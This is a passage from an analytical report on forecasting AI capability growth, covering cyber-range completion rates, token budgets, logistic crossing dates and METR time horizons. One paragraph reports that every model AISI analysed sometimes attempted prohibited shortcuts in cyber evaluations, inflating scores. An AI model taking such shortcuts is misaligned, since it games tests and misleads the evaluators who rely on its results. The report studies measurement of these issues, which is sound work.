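An average number of steps can't be converted into a completion rate without knowing where each run stopped. On a 32-step task, ten runs that all stop at step 22 have the same average as six completed runs and four that stop at step 7. A difficult step can also cause a real jump in the completion rate. If one step blocks every run, improvement on the other steps raises the average, but completions stay at zero until a model learns to pass that step. AISI could make its records much more useful for forecasting by publishing where each run stopped.

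### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also tried to forecast events that had not occurred in testing. They asked whether a model that gives no harmful answer to a few hundred queries would give one after many thousands. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. In most experiments, they calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of a particular harmful answer, which can detect a one-in-a-million chance without waiting for the answer to appear.

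The method uses only the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. It converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of each query's rarity. Extending the line gives the probability expected for the top query in a much larger set. Suppose the top query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top query in a thousand has one in ten thousand. The line then predicts about 0.2% for the top query in ten thousand and 1.7% for the top query in a hundred thousand.

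Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 90,000 queries, based on samples of 100 to 1,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. It also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation.

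These forecasts are useful, but they concern the same model answering more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they noted that real adversaries may adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise estimates the risk of individual queries to predict the worst of a larger set from the same distribution.

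The method is difficult to apply to agents even for a single model. A cyber range is one task, so it has no large set of queries to take the ten highest probabilities from. An agent's success also depends on a long exchange with the network, so evaluators can't calculate its probability from the tokens of one fixed answer and would have to estimate it by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment with at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or about a million responses. A million runs of The Last Ones at $85 each would cost $85 million.

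A new model generation can change every elicitation probability at once. The fitted line describes how risk grows as one model receives more queries, so its slope can't be used to predict how much better the next model will be.

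## Are results from successive models comparable?

Results from successive models are fully comparable only if evaluators gave every model the same tasks, token budget, agent software and scoring rules. Published records often don't meet that standard. For example, models had different token budgets on The Last Ones. Such differences can make capability growth look faster or slower than it was. A binomial interval doesn't account for them, because it covers only random variation between repeated runs under the same conditions.

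### Repeated runs of the same task

Thirty runs of one task provide little information about a model's success rate on other tasks. Repeated runs of a task usually have the same outcome, depending on whether the agent can find the right technique. An average success rate doesn't show how strong this pattern is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same average as one that fails at random.

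The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. Repeating an old task is as informative as trying a new one if ρ is 0, and adds no information if ρ is 1.

When evaluators run n tasks m times each, this correlation multiplies the variance of the average success rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, uses it to convert repeated runs into an effective number of independent trials:

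effective trials = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Repeated runs of a single task never provide more information than 1/ρ independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found very high correlations when language models rated the same item repeatedly, so ten ratings provided as much information as between one and two independent ones.

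Agents are less consistent than that, but the correlation is still large. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran most of its agents 64 times on each question of two tests that require searching and reasoning, and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on one and 0.50 to 0.71 on the other. Neither test involved hacking, so the table uses 0.3 and 0.6 only as plausible values. The table shows how much evidence thirty trials provide about a wider population of tasks.

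| How the thirty trials are divided | Effective trials if ρ = 0.3 | Effective trials if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 1 run each | 30 | 30 |
| 10 tasks, 3 runs each | 19 | 14 |
| 6 tasks, 5 runs each | 14 | 9 |
| 3 tasks, 10 runs each | 8 | 5 |
| 1 task, 30 runs | 3 | 1.6 |

Suppose a model succeeds in 9 of 30 trials, spread over six tasks with five runs each. If the trials are independent, the Wilson interval is 17% to 48%. If the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) is 0.6, the 30 trials are equivalent to only about nine independent ones, and the interval widens to about 10% to 62%. Related questions cause the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage tripled after accounting for the grouping.

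The beta-binomial model describes variation between tasks directly. Each task has its own true success rate, which comes from a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the results on that task are then binomial. Menssen and Rathjens (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, use the model in toxicology, where the share of untreated rats that develop tumours varies from study to study. The number of successes in m runs of one task has the variance:

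m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(1 + a + b)

This is the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect. For example, if true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, a and b are both 1, the average rate is 50% and ρ is one third. If an evaluator picks a task at random and runs it ten times, every score from 0 to 10 is equally likely, at 9% each. Under a binomial model with the same average, the chance of 0 out of 10 would be only 0.1%. So an evaluator who took a score of 0 on one task as proof of low general ability would often be wrong.

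*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits this statistical model to the number of successes on each problem to predict how often a language model will solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Evaluators need results from several tasks to estimate ρ, so one cyber range isn't enough.

Correlated trials make chance rises and falls in scores larger than a binomial interval implies, so false trends in either direction are more common. The correlation doesn't bias the trend on average. False trends are less of a problem when every model attempts the same tasks, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the scores. In one of Miller's examples, comparing two models question by question reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by a third.

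But progress on one set of tasks may differ from progress on others. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Luck probably explains some of these reversals. If two models both have a true success rate of 50% on a task and get five runs each, the newer one will score lower 38% of the time.

### Larger token budgets

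To see how many failures come only from running out of tokens, AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed earlier parts of a run so the agent could keep working after its context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) was full.

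About 8% of AISI's tasks yielded a success only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. In AISI's example, a model's success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling.

Results in other subjects are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers ran six models on five tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They used the same agent software throughout and ran each task five times with feedback on the answers and five times without. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very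 hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added 0.3 points.

McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier results from AISI's cyber tests. All ten models tested on the shorter exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it was stuck early in the network, and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

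AISI's 2026 post *More compute, more capability* shows how the token budget affects the 80% time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a model is expected to succeed 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If horizons doubled every four months at the small budget, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

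A fixed token cap affects longer tasks first. For each of 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would need. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on week-long tasks. Newer models are the ones that can solve the long tasks, so a small cap understates their ability more than that of older models.

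### Holding the budget fixed or raising it

Evaluators can keep a small token budget so that new scores are comparable with old ones, or raise it to measure what the newest models can do. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its time-horizon trend, and acknowledged in May 2026 that this understates what the models can do. Without the cap, success rates on its exercises are too high for it to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

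In AISI's data, a small fixed token budget pushes the trend down, but in other data it could push the trend up. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens per solution on four of six tests. A model that improves only in efficiency will still score higher under a small token budget, so the trend would show growth in capability that an evaluator with a large budget would not find.

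Raising the token budget only for newer models overstates the rate of progress, and the error can be large. AISI estimated one recent model's time horizon at about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. That sixfold increase is about two and a half doublings, which would look like a year of progress at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months.

Evaluators can often avoid choosing a single budget for comparison by running each model with a large budget and recording when it first succeeds. The success rate at any smaller budget is then the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. McFadyen and colleagues construct their curves this way, and they recommend comparing generations over a wide range of shared budgets. The method assumes that an agent would have worked the same way under a smaller budget, which may be false if the agent knows its budget.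 It also doesn't help with older models that are no longer available and had only short runs.

In a note on metrics, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, suggests that a plain score is good enough if evaluators have spent a reasonable amount and spending more barely changes the score. If the score is still rising steeply, the metric needs to account for spending. Extrapolating the score beyond the largest tested budget is risky. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but that at the largest budgets, extending a run improved results more slowly than independent attempts would.

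### Changes to the agent and the scoring

A scaffold is the software around a model that runs its commands, returns the results and manages its memory. Evaluators overstate the trend if they improve the scaffold and test only new models with it, and understate it if they keep an old scaffold that limits newer models. AISI's trend uses a simple scaffold, and AISI says that stronger ones would improve the models' performance.

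Changes to an agent's set-up can affect scores more than a change of model does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent more than 18,000 times on four scientific tasks. They varied the instructions, the time limit, the size of the underlying model, and how the agent reasoned and checked its work. The information in the instructions affected scores more than the time limit or model size did, although the largest model had about eleven times as many parameters as the smallest. About 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same set-up. The experiment used a single family of models and no hacking tasks, but it suggests that the effect of a few added lines of guidance could be mistaken for the improvement from one model generation to the next.

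Scores also depend on whether models get feedback on their answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The extra submissions added 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. Introducing this feedback partway through a series would push the trend up. An accidental advantage for a later model, such as the setup error that gave agents extra starting access on Zero Energy, would do the same.

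AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in its cyber evaluations, which inflates the count of successes unless reviewers find and exclude those runs. If newer models gain more from undetected shortcuts than older ones did, the measured trend rises faster than actual capability. Results also depend on how evaluators score the shortcuts they detect. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours if runs with detected shortcuts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Counting them as failures can push the trend down, because some of those models might have solved the task without the shortcut.

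### Later checkpoints and record-holders

Two checkpoints of Mythos Preview have the same name, but the newer one, which McFadyen and colleagues used, completed The Last Ones twice as often as the one in AISI's April evaluation. If an analyst replaces the earlier score with the newer one but keeps the April date, the rise from Claude Opus 4.6 doubles from 30 to 60 percentage points, which makes the trend steeper. Treating the checkpoints as two generations spreads the same 60 points over two steps. Testing several versions of each new model but only one version of each older model, then keeping each model's best score, also makes the trend steeper.

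Choosing only the best model at each date has a similar effect, because the highest score usually reflects luck as well as capability. AISI fits its time-horizon trend to the most capable models at any given time, and its Frontier AI Trends Report draws lines through the best result so far. This is reasonable if the question is what the most dangerous available model can do, since stronger models remain available after a weaker one is released.

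Suppose every new model has a true success rate of 30% and gets ten trials. The first model's expected score is 30%, but the expected best score is 38% after two models, 47% after five and 53% after ten. A trend line fitted to the record scores would therefore rise even though every model was equally capable. This bias is smaller on AISI's suite of shorter exercises than on a single cyber range, because each model attempts dozens of tasks in the suite.

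AISI checked its trend by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore doesn't depend on any single model, but this check can't detect selection bias, because the remaining models were also chosen for their high scores. Evaluators could correct for the bias by running new trials on each record-setting model and fitting the trend only to those results.

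## What does a logistic curve through one task's success rates show?

A logistic curve fitted to one task's results can show that success rates are rising and roughly when they passed 50%, but only after at least two models have each had some successes and some failures. Before that, the best-fitting curve has no finite slope. Even afterwards, the curve gives little evidence about when models will become reliable at the task.

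### The regression and its crossing date

Suppose model i succeeds in kᵢ of nᵢ trials, and xᵢ is a predictor such as its release date. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of success are a straight line in x:

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = α + βxᵢ

Each model's results are binomial, so the log-likelihood of the whole record, apart from a constant, is:

ℓ(α, β) = Σ [kᵢ ln pᵢ + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

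Software finds the intercept α and slope β that make this sum as large as possible. To find where the curve reaches a threshold c, an analyst sets the log-odds equal to those of c and solves for x:

x* = [ln(c / (1 − c)) − α] / β

For a threshold of 50%, this is −α/β. Toxicologists use the same formula to estimate the dose of a poison that kills half the animals, and E, Hannig and Iyer (2009), in *Fiducial Generalized Confidence Interval for Median Lethal Dose (LD50)*, compare ways of calculating a confidence interval for that dose. The forecasters' problem is much harder because they usually have models on only one side of the threshold, whereas toxicologists can choose doses on both sides of the lethal one.

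The illustrations below use the runs of The Last Ones that had the full budget of 100 million tokens. The predictor is release date, in months from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, rounded to the nearest half month. This puts Sonnet 4.5 at −6.5, GPT-5.1 Codex at −5, Opus 4.5 at −4.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 at −2, GPT-5.4 at −1 and GPT-5.5 at 0.5. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had no release date of its own, so it is assigned 1.

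### March 2026: only failures

The six models released by the end of March 2026 had failed all 40 of their full-budget runs. The likelihood of these results is highest when every success rate is zero, but a logistic curve with a finite intercept always gives a rate above zero. Maximum-likelihood software therefore keeps lowering the intercept towards minus infinity, and the crossing date is undefined.

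Curves that predict very different futures fit such a record well. A steep curve that reaches a 50% success rate in April 2026, with a slope of 3 per month, gives the 40 failures a probability of 59%. A shallow curve that reaches 50% a year later, with a slope of 0.4 per month, gives them a probability of 88%, and a curve that never rises can give them an even higher one.

Statisticians call this problem separation. It arises whenever some cutoff in x divides the failures from the successes. A record with no successes is the extreme case. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) cites a proof by Albert and Anderson that a logistic regression has an infinite estimate if and only if the data are separated. Separation is most common in small samples. In simulations for *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on dose-finding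 trials, complete separation occurred in 18% of data sets with 49 subjects, 3% of those with 98 and none of those with 490.

Software does not always report the failure. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) gives an example in which a standard program returned a coefficient of 15.98 with a standard error of 602.91. An analyst who put those numbers into the crossing formula would get a meaningless date.

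When a yes-or-no outcome is completely separated, *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) concludes that meaningful estimation is impossible, while *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) shows that some inference is still valid. Both conclusions hold for the March record, which gives no estimate of the crossing date but does give a lower limit. If success rates do not fall over time, the crossing came after GPT-5.4, because a model with a true rate of 50% would fail ten times in a row only 0.1% of the time. The record gives no upper limit. Analysts can get a finite estimate by using Firth's method, which pulls the estimates towards zero, or a prior, but the date then depends heavily on that choice.

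Separation can also occur when there are many successes. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its finished runs and GPT-6.2 Astra all 12. Any curve that rises steeply enough between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fits perfectly. The crossing is therefore narrowed to the gap between those two releases, but the slope is unknown.

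### April and May 2026: the first successes

Mythos Preview completed the task in three of ten runs, after every earlier model had failed every run. These results still don't give a usable curve, because the best-fitting slope is infinite. The fitted success rate is zero for every earlier model, 30% for Mythos Preview and 100% for any model released later. That forecast soon proved wrong when GPT-5.5 completed the task in only two of ten runs.

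GPT-5.5 was the second model with a mixed result, so from 30 April the regression has a finite solution. The intercept is −1.69 and the slope is 1.70 per month, so the odds of success multiply by about 5.5 every month. The curve reaches 50% at 1.69/1.70 = 0.99 months, or about 7 May. But the slope's standard error is 0.94, more than half the slope.

In AISI's May results, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Adding these results raises the slope to 1.94 (standard error 0.70) and moves the estimated crossing back to about 30 April.

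The May fit uses 70 trials, but most of them barely affect the estimate. A model's weight in the regression is nᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is close to zero when its fitted success rate pᵢ is close to zero. The three models with successes account for 94% of the total weight. The 15 runs of Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Opus 4.5 account for less than 0.01%, and removing them would not visibly change the estimate. Fitting only the three successful models gives a slope of about 1.3 with a standard error of 1.0, which is compatible with no growth, so the evidence for growth comes from the contrast between those models and the failures of February and March.

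The regression also assumes that each model's true success rate lies exactly on the curve, so its score differs from the fitted rate only by chance. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from different companies with different training methods, so their true rates probably deviate somewhat from the curve. Three informative models are too few to measure that deviation, and if it is large, every interval below is too narrow.

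### Intervals for the crossing date

The time until the curve crosses the threshold is inversely proportional to its slope, so errors in the slope have lopsided effects. If the true slope is twice the estimate, the curve takes half as long to reach the threshold. If it is half the estimate, the curve takes twice as long, and if it is zero, the curve never reaches it. A fair interval for the crossing date therefore extends further after the estimated date than before it.

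The delta method ignores this asymmetry. It treats the ratio as if it were a straight-line function of α and β near the estimate, which gives a standard error of:

√(v₁₁ + 2x*v₁₂ + x*²v₂₂) / |β|

Here v₁₁ and v₂₂ are the variances of the intercept and slope, and v₁₂ is their covariance. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it is always symmetric and finite.

Fieller's method avoids the division. It takes each candidate date x in turn and asks whether the fitted log-odds on that date are compatible with the threshold:

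|α + βx − ln(c / (1 − c))| ≤ 1.96 × √(v₁₁ + 2xv₁₂ + x²v₂₂)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in x. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) describes three possible results. The set of compatible dates is an ordinary interval if the slope differs significantly from zero. Otherwise it is either every date outside a gap or the entire time line. The paper also cites proofs that any method that always gives a bounded answer for a ratio can have coverage far below its stated level.

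A profile-likelihood interval uses the likelihood directly instead of a normal approximation. For each candidate date, the analyst makes the curve cross the threshold on that date, finds the best-fitting slope, and keeps the date if the log-likelihood is within 1.92 of its overall maximum. For a bootstrap interval, the analyst resamples each model's runs many times, refits the curve each time, and takes the middle 95% of the crossing dates.

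The table applies all four methods to the record of 30 April, with a threshold of 50%.

| Method | 95% interval for the crossing date |
|---|---|
| Delta | 4 April to 9 June 2026 |
| Fieller | 18 April 2026 onwards with no upper limit, or before late May 2025 |
| Profile likelihood | 19 April to early September 2026 |
| Bootstrap | about 20 April to late June 2026 |

Fieller's method gives a second range, before late May 2025, because the slope is not significantly different from zero in the normal approximation (p = 0.07). The method therefore also admits falling curves, which would have passed 50% long ago. If GPT-5.5 had had just one more success, scoring three in ten instead of two, the slope would have been barely significant and the interval would have run from April 2026 to about the end of 2029.

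The bootstrap interval is too short for a different reason. A model with no successes in the original trials has none in any resample, so the method treats the earlier models as certain to fail. About 3% of the resamples also have no finite fit, because they include none of Mythos Preview's successes.

Profile likelihood is probably the best of the four methods for this record. The likelihood falls steeply as the slope approaches zero and slowly as it increases, and a likelihood-ratio test rejects a zero slope (p = 0.002). Fieller's method misses this because it assumes the likelihood is symmetric around the estimate. But the profile-likelihood cutoff of 1.92 comes from large-sample theory, which is unreliable when two models provide most of the information.

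E and colleagues tested the delta, Fieller and likelihood-ratio methods on 18 simulated designs with 1,000 data sets each. In one design, with six doses and six animals per dose, the delta and Fieller methods produced no interval for 26% of the data sets because at most one dose had a mixed result. With 20 animals per dose, this fell to 0.4%. When all the methods produced intervals, the delta intervals were usually the shortest and the Fieller intervals the longest.

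E and colleagues recommend a fourth method, the fiducial interval, which derives a distribution for the crossing point from the data without a prior. In their simulations, the interval was always finite and its coverage stayed close to 95%. This is consistent with the proofs that von Luxburg and Franz cite, which concern the worst case, where the true slope is close to zero. The simulations all had a real slope and doses on both sides of the crossing. A forecaster who is still waiting for the first model above 50% can't be sure of either condition, so the good coverage may not hold.

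By mid-May the slope is clearly positive and Fieller's interval for the 50% crossing is bounded, from 18 April to 30 May. The estimated date for a 90% success rate is 4 June, but its interval is much longer, from mid-May to mid-September, and most of it falls after the estimate.

### Choosing the predictor

Release date is the most convenient predictor because it is public for every model and its future values don't have to be forecast. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) see no inherent reason why date should affect performance, but suggest that it summarises growth in training compute and improvements in algorithms. A logistic curve fitted to release date assumes that the log-odds of success rise by the same amount every month, however many models companies release. If the predictor is generation number instead, the log-odds rise by the same amount with each generation, and forecasters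 must also predict how often new generations will be released.

A date is also a poor predictor for models behind the frontier. The curve fitted in May reaches a 98% success rate by the end of June 2026, but AISI reported no completions for the open-weight models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which it tested around that time. The curve can describe only the leading models, so someone has to decide which models count as leading.

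Training compute is closer to a cause of capability, but companies no longer publish it for most leading models. The usual estimates leave out all training after the first phase, as well as the computation a model uses while it works, which matters a great deal on cyber ranges. A forecaster who uses compute must also predict how fast companies will increase it.

The third option is a general capability index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is a logistic function of one quantity, which is the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, times a slope for that benchmark. It estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150 fixes the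 scale (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

In tests on 38 models, Pimpale and colleagues fitted logistic curves to older models and predicted the benchmark scores of newer ones. The typical error was 15 percentage points when they predicted from release date, 10 from training compute, 8 from a rating based on people's votes between chatbot answers, and 7 from a summary of the models' scores on other benchmarks. General measures of capability predicted scores much better than release dates did. But the comparison favors those measures, because it used the newer models' actual ratings and scores, which nobody knows before those models exist.

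A curve fitted against an index therefore gives the score at which a task's success rate reaches 50%, and converting that score to a date requires a second forecast, of how fast the best score will rise. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If a task's 50% crossing is 5 points above today's best model, it is about four months away at the faster pace and ten months away at the slower one.

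Index scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. Ordinary logistic regression treats the scores as exact, and random errors in them tend to flatten the slope, which makes the predicted crossing later. A model can also have strengths and weaknesses that a single score doesn't show. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their general capability predicted. A model trained heavily on hacking could pass a threshold on a cyber range without much change in its index score.

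### Why the lower half does not reveal the upper half

When success is rare, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential one, because p / (1 − p) is close to p. Early results can therefore show how fast a success rate is multiplying, but not where the growth will slow down. If the rate can never exceed some ceiling L, the curve becomes:

p = L / (1 + e^−(α + βx))

At low success rates, the logistic curve is approximately L × e^(α + βx), where L is the ceiling. Halving L and doubling e^α leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged, so L and α cannot be determined separately from early data. The table shows an example with a slope of 1 per month.

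| Month | Success rate, ceiling of 100% | Success rate, ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 42.2% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 46.8% |

The first curve crosses 50% in month 4 and the second never does. In month 2, an evaluator would need about 5,000 trials to tell them apart with 80% power. In month 5, when one curve is at 73% and the other at 42%, a few dozen trials would be enough, but by then the first curve has crossed the 50% threshold.

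A ceiling can be below 100% because of errors in a benchmark's questions or answers, as Ho and colleagues mention. On a cyber range, a model may refuse some runs, or a network fault may spoil others. Forecasters usually assume a value for the ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues set it at 100% for two of the three agent benchmarks they forecast. For the third, RE-Bench, which tests AI research and compares scores with those of human experts, they used an outside estimate of the best achievable score.

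A curve that assumes a ceiling of 100% predicts the crossing too early if the real ceiling is lower. Predictions can also be too late. In Ho and colleagues' data, most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, where the curve is flat, and the fitted difficulty of those benchmarks is probably too high. That would make their 50% crossings look further away than they are.

Forecasts of high thresholds are the most vulnerable to these errors. Pimpale and colleagues estimated that the best agents would reach 90% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Their interval for matching human experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They computed both intervals by bootstrapping with the ceiling held fixed, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the ceiling.

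A curve that fits past data better does not necessarily predict when growth will slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted several curves to METR's time horizons, found that an S-shaped one matched the data best, and predicted that capabilities would level off in the near future. METR's exponential trend, fitted to the same data, keeps rising. Three months after the paper, AISI calculated from METR's data that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included, so the newest result showed no sign of the predicted plateau.

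## Does combining many tasks into a time horizon give a firmer trend?

Combining many tasks gives a much firmer estimate of how fast capability is growing than any single task can. METR's time horizons are based on more than 200 tasks, and errors that could double or halve every model's horizon would barely change the estimated growth rate. The horizon of an individual model is much less certain. Neither the growth rate nor a model's horizon shows when models will succeed at a particular dangerous task.

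### From task results to a trend line

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people between about a second and 30 hours. METR sorts them into 79 families of similar tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks under timed conditions. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average would. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid human time.

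Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve to that model's results alone, with task length as the predictor:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is the steepness of the curve. The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^β. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the two horizons are:

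50% horizon = h

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For example, METR estimated in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and its figures imply a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is then 12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1 hour 10 minutes. The same curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

Large families of similar tasks could dominate the fit, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR computes the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. Reproducing the whole analysis takes about 300,000 fits.

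The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date. If the logarithm is to base 2 and the line rises by b per month, the horizon doubles every 1/b months. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. METR's trend uses all the models that were the best at their release, not just two.

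Eight attempts at each of 228 tasks make 1,824 trials per model, but repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts at one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. With a correlation of 0.6 between attempts, the 1,824 trials would provide about as much information as 350 independent ones, which is still far more than a cyber range provides.

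### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

In a March 2026 sensitivity study, METR varied the analysis in several ways to see how much the time horizons would change, and concluded that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. The bootstrap intervals include that uncertainty and often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Most of the other reasonable changes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models but left them within these intervals.

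The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a strong model fails a few of them, fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. METR showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

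METR therefore tried other curves. Some allow a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, some have thicker tails, and some, such as a rolling average, assume no particular shape. Compared with the standard fit, the reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves' accuracy, METR removed one family of tasks at a time, refitted each curve and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope β for every AI model predicted them best, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

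Removing the public tasks had little effect on most models' 50% horizons, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, the test of AI research, which supplies only five of the 228 tasks. Opus 4.6 scored much higher than Opus 4.5 on four of those five, rising from 0% to 100% on one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon estimate.

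The human times are also noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose times are too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggests that frontier models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, though METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

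The table shows the effect of these choices on Opus 4.6. The shared-slope figure is calculated from METR's noise-corrected result.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
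| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

### Why the growth rate is more stable

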